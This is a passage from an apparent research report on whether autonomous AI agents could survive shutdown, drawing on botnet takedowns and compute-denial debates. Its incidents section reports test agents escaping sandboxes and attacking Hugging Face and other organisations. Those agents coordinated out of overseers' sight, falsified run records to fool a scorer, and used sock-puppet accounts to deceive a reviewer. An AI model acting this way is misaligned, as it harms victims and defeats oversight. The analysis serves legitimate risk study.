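An agent trying to survive might not share these habits. It could refuse refunds, exploit its customers or leave its suppliers unpaid. The losses in the trials therefore don't show the most an agent could earn. Andon Labs also chose a difficult kind of business, and an agent free to choose would be unlikely to start by leasing a shop in San Francisco.

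But the profits that ruthless models make in tests may not carry over to the real world either. Simulated customers don't dispute payments or report sellers who cheat them. Petersson himself told PYMNTS that simulated tests fail to capture how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure, according to *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. On a real platform, dishonesty could raise an agent's income for a few weeks and then get its account closed.

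The trials also protected the agents from the most important controls. Andon Labs provided the legal identity and the credit card, and its staff could step in when an agent was about to break the law. Without that help, the same agents would probably have done worse. The company's support biases the results in the opposite direction from the use of cooperative agents, and the two effects cannot be separated using the financial results.

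Researchers could test part of this safely with the agreement of a cloud company and a payment company. They could give an agent a fixed sum and let it choose any lawful work, while the companies applied the checks they use for unknown customers. The researchers could then record how long each account lasted. This would show how an honest agent fares under ordinary controls, but researchers would still have to estimate a criminal agent's prospects from the history of human criminals.

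## Incidents of 2026 in which agents reached real systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in their tests had acted against real companies or people on the internet, though nobody had planned this. The targets had their own staff, security software and weaknesses, which the replication tests and the shop trials lacked.

The systems an agent broke into matter less to the question of survival than how long it went unnoticed, who discovered it, what ended its activity and whose computers it ran on.

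### What the agents reached

The largest incident began inside OpenAI. In July the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's August technical report describes how they got out on 8 July through a flaw in an internal service and attacked Hugging Face, the public site for open models, from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker, they controlled machines in several clusters.

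Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents apparently wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Together they did things that none could have done alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. This is some evidence, from a real incident rather than a model, that agents gain from working in larger groups, which Crawley and Tanaka had only assumed. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading and say these were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

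Anthropic's incidents involved fewer agents and easier targets. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations in six of those runs. The instructions described the environment as an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from it to reach more of the company's systems.

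An agent broke into the third organisation after failing to reach the fictional target it had been given. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into this one using only basic, well-known techniques. The agent would have failed in a sandbox containing only the original target, so the incident shows how a test can understate an agent's chances by leaving out other targets.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. The most serious was a failed attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. AISI has found no resulting harm, so this incident is better evidence about how agents deal with people and accounts than about break-ins.

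In an earlier case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September. These dates do not show where the agent ran or what ended its access.

| Incident | What agents reached | Time unnoticed | Who noticed | What ended it | Where the agents ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
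| Hugging Face, July | Production systems, including administrator-level access to a cluster | About two to four days at Hugging Face, nine days until OpenAI made the connection | Hugging Face's monitoring, then OpenAI | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face removed the agents' access | OpenAI's research environment |
| Three organisations, from April | Login details, a database and a company application | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic, while reviewing old runs | No known action by the victims | A testing partner's environment |
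| Medicare portal, June | A government portal | At least six weeks | OpenAI learned of it in August | Not established | Not established |
| AISI's tests, July | Public code platforms and several developers | Up to three days | AISI's monitoring, and a student who spotted the code | AISI stopped all the runs | AISI's research environment |

### How long nobody noticed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring. The attack began on a Saturday, and on the following Thursday Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had detected it "earlier this week". Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that it lost some time over the weekend.

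Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it did not know which model was involved or whether that model was commercial or open-weight. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruder when it found Hugging Face's login details among files they had stored elsewhere. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the two companies' announcements, made five days apart, described the same intrusion, one as the target and the other as the operator of the agents.

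OpenAI could have intervened earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July revealed that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. About eight weeks passed between the observation in May and the discovery on 20 July.

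The organisations affected in Anthropic's three incidents did worse at detection than Hugging Face. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. It had contacted two of the organisations by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything. In the Medicare case, the government learned of the access 12 weeks after it happened.

These delays are longer than the median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cited in defence of their replication experiment, and they support the claim that many real networks are poorly watched. But the time it takes to discover a break-in doesn't measure how long an agent could have stayed. Anthropic's agents took what they needed for their task and stopped when the run ended; they did not spend 12 weeks on their victims' machines. An agent running a language model on such a machine would have used the processor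 every day, giving the owner many more chances to notice. So none of these delays can be used as the average life of a copy in the birth-death model.

The most active agents were also noticed soonest. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions recovered from the attack. Hugging Face noticed that intrusion within days, while a handful of Anthropic's runs went unnoticed for months. If this pattern holds, an agent that copies itself quickly would survive for less time on each machine than one that does little. With so few cases, though, better security at Hugging Face than at the other victims could explain the difference just as well.

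Language models also helped Hugging Face pick out the important signals, and later reconstructed the agents' attack in hours, when the company would normally have needed days. The first models it tried were commercial ones, which refused to analyse the attackers' commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed the cycle in Anthropic's device experiment, and ran it on its own machines. Defenders without such a language model ready would lose time at the stage when the birth-death model suggests that speed helps them most.

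It is also unclear how well the agents could have hidden if they had tried. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. The agents did try to falsify the records of their own runs, because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two findings may refer to different records. Either way, the agents devised some forms of concealment without being told to, but aimed them mainly at a scorer rather than at the staff of the company they were attacking.

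### What ended the incidents

Hugging Face removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen login details, but the agents were already becoming less active for another reason. Many of their runs at OpenAI ended early on 12 July, while the attack was still going on. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped at the same time. The last action that Hugging Face recovered dates from the afternoon of 13 July. Because so many runs ended, we can't tell how long the defence would have taken against agents that kept running and tried to get back in.

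None of the victims in Anthropic's incidents is known to have stopped an agent. The research model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. Opus 4.7 also identified its target as a real company but carried on. The registry automatically removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published after about an hour, but the package had already run on the 15 systems.

AISI's agents faced the kind of commercial controls that the shop trials left out. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the code-sharing platform GitHub suspended an agent's account, and the agent appealed. The agents also created more accounts and shared some of them. An agent could therefore get around a suspension, at least on a platform where opening an account is free.

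People stopped the attempt to insert malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the proposed change was malicious. The agent edited the code, argued with Demir and used a second account to support its first. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance.

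Mythos 5 ran into a similar obstacle in Anthropic's tests. It needed an email address to publish its package, and the first providers it tried required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for one, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that let it sign up. The agent reached its goal despite being unable to pay, which fits Qu and colleagues' argument that one open route is enough. But an email address is among the easiest things to get online, and an agent that couldn't get the money for a phone number would probably have struggled to rent a GPU for three months.

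### Whose computers the agents ran on

In every incident where the agents' location is known, they ran in an environment that the developer or tester could shut down. This is the main reason none of the incidents shows that an agent can survive.

Hugging Face saw the attack as commands arriving from many short-lived machines, through public services that kept changing. The agents had taken over an unprotected application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. They also kept files in an account at another company. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the base at Modal, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). But the programs there and on Hugging Face's machines only carried out instructions from the agents, which were running in OpenAI's research environment.

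They were therefore provider-dependent agents, and OpenAI supplied the machines for the harness as well as the model. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its network but could not stop them from running, whereas OpenAI could. Once OpenAI stopped them, any programs left outside OpenAI's systems would have had no model to direct them. OpenAI says the agents took login details, code and data from Hugging Face. None of these would let an agent run by itself.

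Anthropic's agents ran in the test environment of Irregular, the company's testing partner. Anthropic reports that none of the models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. AISI's agents ran in the institute's own research environment and did not try to break out. When AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving the system on the morning of 28 July, it ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

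OpenAI took longer, even though it controlled the hardware. It stopped the active tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the family of research models. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, a little-used copy that it had missed and since found. Nobody has suggested that this version was hiding. Defenders would have a much harder time finding copies on strangers' machines, since they would have no inventory to start from.

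The incident fits METR's May 2026 judgement that agents inside AI companies might start a small unauthorised operation but could not keep it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. More than a thousand agents had exchanged messages for days while nobody with the authority to stop them understood what was happening. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it closed the channels they used within hours.

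The agents in these cases were trying to complete a task and already had all the computing power they needed. They had little reason to move elsewhere, so these cases should not be treated as failed attempts at survival. An agent trying to keep itself running might have used its access to Hugging Face's machines differently. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4.6 usually succeeded in installing a working open-weight model on a hijacked server with suitable hardware. The agents at Hugging Face had already done the harder part, getting past a real company's security.

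Even so, a copy installed on Hugging Face's machines would have lasted five days at most. The agents ran their first commands there on 11 July, and the company had rebuilt the affected machines by 16 July. In the earlier worked example, the population doubles every five days if nobody removes copies, and it grows only if copies last more than 7.2 days on average. A population confined to networks like this one would therefore shrink. If the population doubled every day, copies would need to last only about a day and a half, so five days could be enough. A copy would also have lasted much longer on the systems of some of Anthropic's victims.

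### Access that outlasted the agents

Ending a run did not always undo what the agent had achieved. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in an internal service, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and closed 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages.

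Similarly, in AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. These agents shared information on their own, whereas in Anthropic's device experiment the researchers had arranged for each generation to leave notes for the next.

These agents did not survive in the sense used here, because none kept running and the later ones existed only because a laboratory had started them. But the incidents show how a population could recover from heavy losses. If defenders remove all but one copy and miss a working administrator account, the remaining copy does not have to start over. To eliminate such a population, defenders have to find its accounts and stored login details as well as its running copies.

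Agents also adapted to OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July and got past them. The company had closed the paths that the agents had used and withdrawn their shared login from new research work. Within about a day of the tests restarting, agents had found another flaw in the same service and a new way to exchange messages. In the sandbox tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker found no way past defenders who covered the whole network. However, the people who made OpenAI's repairs had not yet understood how closely the agents were working together.

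### The incidents that nobody counts

Researchers can study only the incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It then found three incidents that it had not known about and that, as far as is known, the victims had not noticed either. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. Risky Bulletin, a cybersecurity newsletter, has since added Meta's AI to the list.

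AI companies and institutes can search detailed records of what their agents did, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model has no reason to publish such records. If the criminal's agent broke into a company and nobody there noticed, the case would probably never become public. The known incidents therefore leave out the agents that hide best, and may understate how long an agent can go undetected. But the lack of reports is not evidence that such agents exist, because reports would be missing whether there were many of them or none.

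The test conditions bias the evidence the other way, at least on how often agents do such things. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the harness and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. Anthropic likewise says its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

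The tasks also encouraged agents to look for a way out of the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. At AISI, some agents received the wrong instructions, which made them believe that no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved even with correct instructions.

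Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The AISI figure includes lesser actions as well as attempted attacks, and those agents had open access to the internet. Neither rate is a sensible estimate for agents in ordinary use.

Safeguards make a commercial model less likely to attack someone, but they matter less to whether it is able to, because it could still do so if somebody removed them. Tests without safeguards are the relevant ones for a self-hosted agent, since its operator is free to remove them. The Hugging Face attack differs from that case because the model behind most of it was an advanced one that nobody outside OpenAI could download.

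The agents also had resources that would be hard to match outside a large company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, let some reason at far greater length than its customers can, and paid for all the computing. If each of the 700 agents in the attack had needed its own GPU at $1 an hour, the rent would have been $16,800 a day. A population of self-hosted agents would have to earn that much money or steal the computing before it could mount an attack of the same size, and keep doing so while the victims, hosting companies and police were looking for it.

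## How long botnets and online criminals last against takedowns and arrests

Police and security companies have been trying to shut down botnets for more than twenty years, so botnets are the closest thing we have to a record of how long unwanted software lasts when people try to remove it. The record is patchy because most accounts come from the police forces and companies that carried out the takedowns, which usually report what they seized, not how many machines stayed infected. The comparison with AI agents is also limited because people run botnets, whereas an agent would have to manage without human help.

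### Sality, Kimwolf and the ones that came back

The Sality botnet ran from 2003 until 31 August 2026. *Peer Pressure* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike's account of its own operation to take down Sality, gives two reasons why the botnet lasted so long. Infected machines passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize. The malware also attached itself to ordinary programs and spread when people shared files or drives, with no effort from the operator. According to CyberScoop, Sality infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime. Just over 15,000 machines were still infected at the end.

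These two figures allow a very rough estimate of the average life of a copy, which the replication tests could not measure. Eleven million infections in 23 years is about 1,300 a day. If a population loses machines about as fast as it gains them, its size equals the number of new infections per day multiplied by the average life of an infection. With a population of 15,000 machines, an infection would have lasted about 11 days. Sality was probably much larger in earlier years, and if it averaged 150,000 machines, an infection would have lasted almost four months. Both estimates are longer than the 7.2 days that copies had to last in the worked example. The 11 million may count some machines twice and miss repeat infections, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

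The Kimwolf botnet lasted a far shorter time. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reports that it grew out of an older botnet called Aisuru in October 2025. It spread quickly because it could reach devices that home routers normally shield from the rest of the internet. *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, from Cybernews, gives its size as more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. On 2 January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf had used to grow, which slowed its spread somewhat.

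On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two competing botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The American part of the operation, authorised by a court, targeted the botnets' control servers (Paganini, 2026, *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators*). Two months later, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom American prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

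| Botnet | Reported size | Time before the takedown | Action | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | Over 11 million devices in total, over 15,000 at the end | 23 years | Partners cut the machines off from the operator and seized domains in August 2026 | Malware already on the machines keeps running |
| Aisuru | Part of a total of over three million for four botnets | More than a year | Authorities seized domains and servers in March 2026 | No public figure for the fall in size |
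| Kimwolf | Over 1.8 million devices in 2025 | About five months | The same operation, then an arrest in May 2026 | No public figure for the fall in size, and no confirmed return |

The March operation probably did little to make the devices safer. Other botnets had already copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same machines, so when one criminal lost a device, another could soon take it over.

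Older cases show that a takedown can be temporary. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. By November its operators were rebuilding it. The creators of the Mirai botnet pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had already published the source code, and other people have been building botnets from it ever since. Mirai is the more worrying case for open-weight agents, because anyone with the files can start again without the original operator.

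Kimwolf lasted five months and Sality 23 years, probably because Kimwolf attracted much more attention. Its attacks reached a record of nearly 30 terabits per second, and some hit internet addresses of the US Department of Defense. Sality's operator mostly stole small amounts of cryptocurrency. The AI incidents of 2026 showed signs of the same pattern.

Famous botnets also make survival look easier than it is. Hardly anyone hears of a botnet that defenders wipe out in its first week, and the birth-death model suggests that most failures come early. Undiscovered botnets have no takedown date and are also missing from the record, which could make survival look harder than it is.

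### What a takedown attacks

Most takedowns target the connection between the operator and the infected machines. In the Sality botnet, each infected machine checked every 40 minutes which peers on its list were still online, and it trusted any machine that answered correctly. CrowdStrike used this routine to replace the real peers on the lists with its own servers, a technique called sinkholing. Defenders had used similar methods against the GameOver Zeus botnet in 2014 and the Kelihos botnet in 2017.

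The botnet Glassworm, which targeted software developers, had four control channels, some of them built on public services. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the company cut all four at once on 26 May 2026, together with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. CrowdStrike told TechRadar that if they had cut only one, the operators could have rebuilt quickly through the others.

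An AI population would share some of these weak points and lack others.

| Target | Role in the botnet cases | Self-hosted agents | Provider-dependent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control servers | Main target for Kimwolf and Glassworm | Not needed, unless copies share a server for coordination or for the model | The model provider plays this part |
| Domain names | Authorities seized some for Sality and for Kimwolf and its rivals | Needed only if copies use them to find each other | The same |
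| Hosting | Authorities seized virtual servers | A weak point for rented machines, less so for hijacked ones | A weak point, but a cheap one to replace |
| Payments | Transaction records helped to identify a suspect | Needed for rent | Needed for rent and usually for the model |
| Operator | One arrest in the Kimwolf case | None, unless a person launched the agent | None, though somebody's name may be on the account |

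Provider-dependent agents are the most like ordinary botnets, because they stop when they lose contact with the model. Accounts at several providers would help them for the same reason that four channels helped Glassworm's operators. But the Glassworm takedown shows that companies can coordinate to the minute once they know all the channels.

When CrowdStrike cut Sality off, the infected machines could no longer receive new tasks and became useless to the operator, although the malware already on them kept running and infected files can presumably still spread. A self-hosted agent cut off in the same way would lose touch with the other copies, but its own model could go on deciding what to do next. An operation that counts as a success against a botnet could therefore leave thousands of agents running.

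Somebody has to clean each machine to remove the agents themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how Shadowserver reports the infections it finds to internet providers and national response teams, which help notify the victims. Each owner then has to read the message, believe it and act. There appear to be no public figures on how many of Sality's victims have done so.

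### Agents are heavier than malware but can change

Sality's code was small enough to fit inside other programs, and almost any old Windows computer could run it. A capable agent needs far more memory and processing power, and as Anthropic's TV boxes showed, spreading a model over weak devices makes it extremely slow. Probably few of Sality's last 15,000 hosts could have run a useful model. Machines that can run one are more valuable, so their owners are more likely to look after them. In this respect, the botnet record overstates how long an agent would last.

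The same applies to money if the agent rents its machines. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 with the program that was the botnet's main source of income for eight years. That is about $19,000 a year, enough to rent two GPUs at $1 an hour. If the operator had kept all the stolen coins, they would have been worth about $1.35 million at their peak in January 2025, and other programs brought in additional money. But $1.35 million spread over eight years would pay for fewer than 20 GPUs. An income that supported one criminal and a botnet for years would support only a very small population of agents, though a small population can still survive if its copies do not all fail together.

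The comparison favours agents when defenders find a weakness. Sality's operator could not repair the flaw that CrowdStrike used, because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. The botnet's machines still behaved in 2026 as they had 20 years earlier. An agent might notice that its peers had disappeared and change how it looked for them. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they found a new way to exchange messages within about a day of the tests restarting.

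Agents that adapt can still be infiltrated, though. Sality failed because its machines trusted other machines without verifying them, and agents have done the same. In AISI's tests, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had advertised in public messages. A defender could post such messages too. Agents that checked one another's identity more carefully would be harder to deceive, but they would also find it harder to regain contact after losing it.

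### Whether an agent could replace the operator

Many recoveries, including Emotet's, happened because of human operators, who replace lost servers, write new versions, collect the money and decide when to lie low. Sality's operator had less to do because infections renewed themselves. In that respect Sality came close to surviving without support, even though it had no intelligence. It relied on its small size and a huge supply of neglected computers, two advantages that today's agents lack.

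Agents can already do parts of an operator's job. The best models can usually set up a system on a new machine, and some agents at AISI opened new accounts when they needed them. Getting money would be harder, though a population with only a few GPUs would need little. It is much less clear that an agent could direct a recovery lasting months. METR found that agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary, which are the skills an operator needs after a takedown.

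Running a botnet may not take exceptional skill. The man charged in the Kimwolf case is a 23-year-old Canadian, and KrebsOnSecurity's sources named a 15-year-old in Germany as the other prime suspect. They are accused of running one of the largest botnets of its time, and it is now modest to assume that an agent could match the abilities of a competent young programmer. According to KrebsOnSecurity, investigators traced the Canadian through internet addresses, account details, payments and chat records, and he had allegedly done little to separate his criminal identity from his real one.

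An agent would leave most of the same traces as a human criminal, but they would lead to a machine or an account instead of a person. Shutting down that machine or account would remove one copy of the agent, while an arrest can remove the only person able to rebuild a network. The threat of prison also would not deter an agent.

The operator's main advantage is being outside the network. An operator who is still free after police seize every server has the code and probably some money, and can start again. A population of AI agents has no equivalent unless it keeps a copy apart from the rest. Emotet was gone for about ten months. Renting one GPU for that long at $1 an hour costs roughly $7,300, so a reserve copy with some savings could afford to wait. But it would face a problem that criminals also have and often handle badly. Staying in contact with the others gives investigators a trail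 to follow, but without contact the copy may not find out that the others are gone.

### The 2024 debate on denying agents computing power

If agents depend on scarce hardware, authorities could try to keep it from them. Researchers debated this in May and June 2024 in the comments on an Alignment Forum post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). Segerie called for an international treaty and compared a self-replicating agent to a virus that becomes endemic. Segerie argued that an agent could pay for copies of itself if it steadily earned the $1 an hour that a GPU costs. The number of copies would probably level off, but removing them all would cost too much, because the agent could lie dormant on private computers and people could download the model and restart it.

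One commenter argued the opposite, saying that such agents would operate on the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to shut them down. The more work they did, the easier they would be to detect, and once they spent millions of dollars on computing they would look like a large criminal organisation. The commenter conceded that crimes that bring in money are hard to stop, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop agents from paying for computing. The commenter also argued that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue agents.

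Another commenter replied that the world has many GPUs that nobody tracks, from gaming cards to data-centre chips, and that many companies rent them out with hardly any identity checks. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without showing identification. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep theirs loose, perhaps to attract AI specialists frustrated by the new controls. Agents could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, and police and armies have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgent groups.

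The reply claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down *completely*, even with a concerted effort. Its author did not expect agents to capture even 5% of the world's GPUs, and agreed that the authorities could shut them out of most of the supply. The sceptic was mostly talking about agents big enough to matter, so both can be right. Survival as defined here depends on whether the last few copies can be found.

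This dispute depends heavily on the size of the model. A participant estimated that a very large model, of about ten terabytes, would have to be split over 20 servers with eight GPUs each. At $1 an hour per GPU, that would cost about $1.4 million a year, and a customer spending that much is hard to overlook. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, needs only one GPU, which costs under $9,000 a year at the same rate. Since 2024, the hardware a replicating agent needs has become much more ordinary, which weakens the case that restrictions would be easy. A rule strict enough to catch one rented GPU would also affect students, small companies and hobbyists.

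Sality gives some support to both sides. Its last 15,000 machines show how long the remnant of a botnet can last when nobody thinks it is worth taking down. But the remnant consists of old computers used for small thefts, which fits the sceptic's picture of life on the fringes.

It is also uncertain whether governments would make the effort. One commenter put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at around 60%. Their doubts were partly that they knew of no law against such agents and that dozens of countries would have to cooperate. If the agents did no obvious harm, many people might not care. Another participant expected companies running their own agents for profit to drive the price of AI work down towards the cost of computing. That would leave little income for a rogue agent that relied on honest work, though it would not hurt one that stole.

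### Last resorts and what they would cost

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. It doesn't estimate the financial cost of any of them, but describes the damage they would do to everyone else.

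Nuclear weapons exploded in space would create electromagnetic pulses that could destroy electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Buildings would protect many computers, especially in large data centres, but power grids could be badly damaged. Other nuclear states might also interpret the explosions as a first strike and retaliate.

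Shutting down the internet would cut an AI's copies off from one another, but it would also stop payments, public safety systems and other essential services. The shutdown would probably also be incomplete. Most of the companies that carry the internet's main traffic are likely outside the United States, and there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer stresses that this would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

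The third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or find and delete it. Vermeer considers this relatively promising, because defenders could give such programs whole data centres while the rogue AI had to gather hijacked machines. It is also the most speculative option. A defending program might lose if it had strict limits, but might be hard to control afterwards if it were independent enough to win.

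Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to work reliably. The study considers only a catastrophe and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so it does not show that nobody could stop a rogue AI, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. Vermeer writes that local measures would probably be better where the targets are known. They are also closer to how botnet takedowns work. A few hundred agents renting servers would not justify a nuclear explosion, so defenders would have to deal with them as they dealt with Sality, through seizures in several countries, help from companies and notices to owners.

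Vermeer recommends arranging that kind of cooperation before a crisis. Such cooperation would depend on knowing what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, people playing senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correctly identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had records of what they had done. If a self-hosted agent were running on hijacked machines in several countries, there might be no company with such records.

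## Help from people

Human operators rebuilt many of the botnets that came back after a takedown. An AI agent might also get human help, but in most tests it works alone. When a file transfer failed in Palisade's experiment, for example, the agent couldn't ask anyone for help. If people outside the laboratory would lend an agent an account or restart it after a crash, tests of agents working alone understate its chances of survival.

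The definition of survival excludes an operator's support, which makes it harder to apply when an agent gets help from other people. An agent that pays a stranger for one errand, and could hire someone else next time, is still supporting itself. A reasonable test is whether the agent would keep running if any one of its helpers stopped helping.

People might help an AI agent for different reasons. Some would do it for pay, perhaps without knowing that they work for an AI. Others might be attached to an AI persona, believe that AI systems deserve freedom, or hope to profit from crime. An owner might also deliberately start an agent and then leave it to run unsupervised.

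### Workers for hire

Agents can already hire people. Luna, the agent that ran Andon Labs' shop, found decorators and paid them, though with its owner's money. On 1 February 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked in *Into the mist* what would happen when agents started posting paid tasks for humans. RentAHuman, a website built for that purpose, opened the same day, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. It pays workers in cryptocurrency, which suits an agent that cannot open a bank account.

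In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Software had posted at least 99 of them through channels meant for programs. The busiest account using these channels typically posted a new task every 28 seconds, much faster than a person would type. But people also write programs that post tasks, and the researchers could not rule out a human behind any of the accounts, so we don't know how many of the 99 listings came from an AI agent acting on its own.

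Workers can't tell from the site's label whether software is hiring them. The site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came from software. An account named Clawdia posted a job delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Anyone who took the job would not have seen the reason for the delivery.

Some listings offered money for things an agent trying to survive would need. Eight involved account fraud, such as opening accounts in bulk for $12 to $15 each, and one of these received 87 applications. The median pay across all listings was $25 per worker.

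Few of these jobs led to a hire, however. The listings had room for 12,049 workers. Mehta and Deshkumar give two inconsistent figures for how many places were filled, both below 3%. One of the researchers completed a small task as part of an application but was never accepted or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

The market still looked thin in May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 genuine tasks, of which 404 had already been cancelled. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and those came from 20 account names. Two competing sites were almost empty. RentAHuman's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, mentions live projects such as an AI-managed laundromat, but a project like that has an owner.

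An agent also has to check that a worker has done the job. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of tasks required a photo as proof and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. A photo may be enough to confirm a delivery, but an agent could not use one to check whether the person who opened an account for it had kept a copy of the password.

### Persuading people to help

An agent without money could try to talk people into helping. The best evidence that it might succeed is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and other institutions. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.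 Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from the canvassers.

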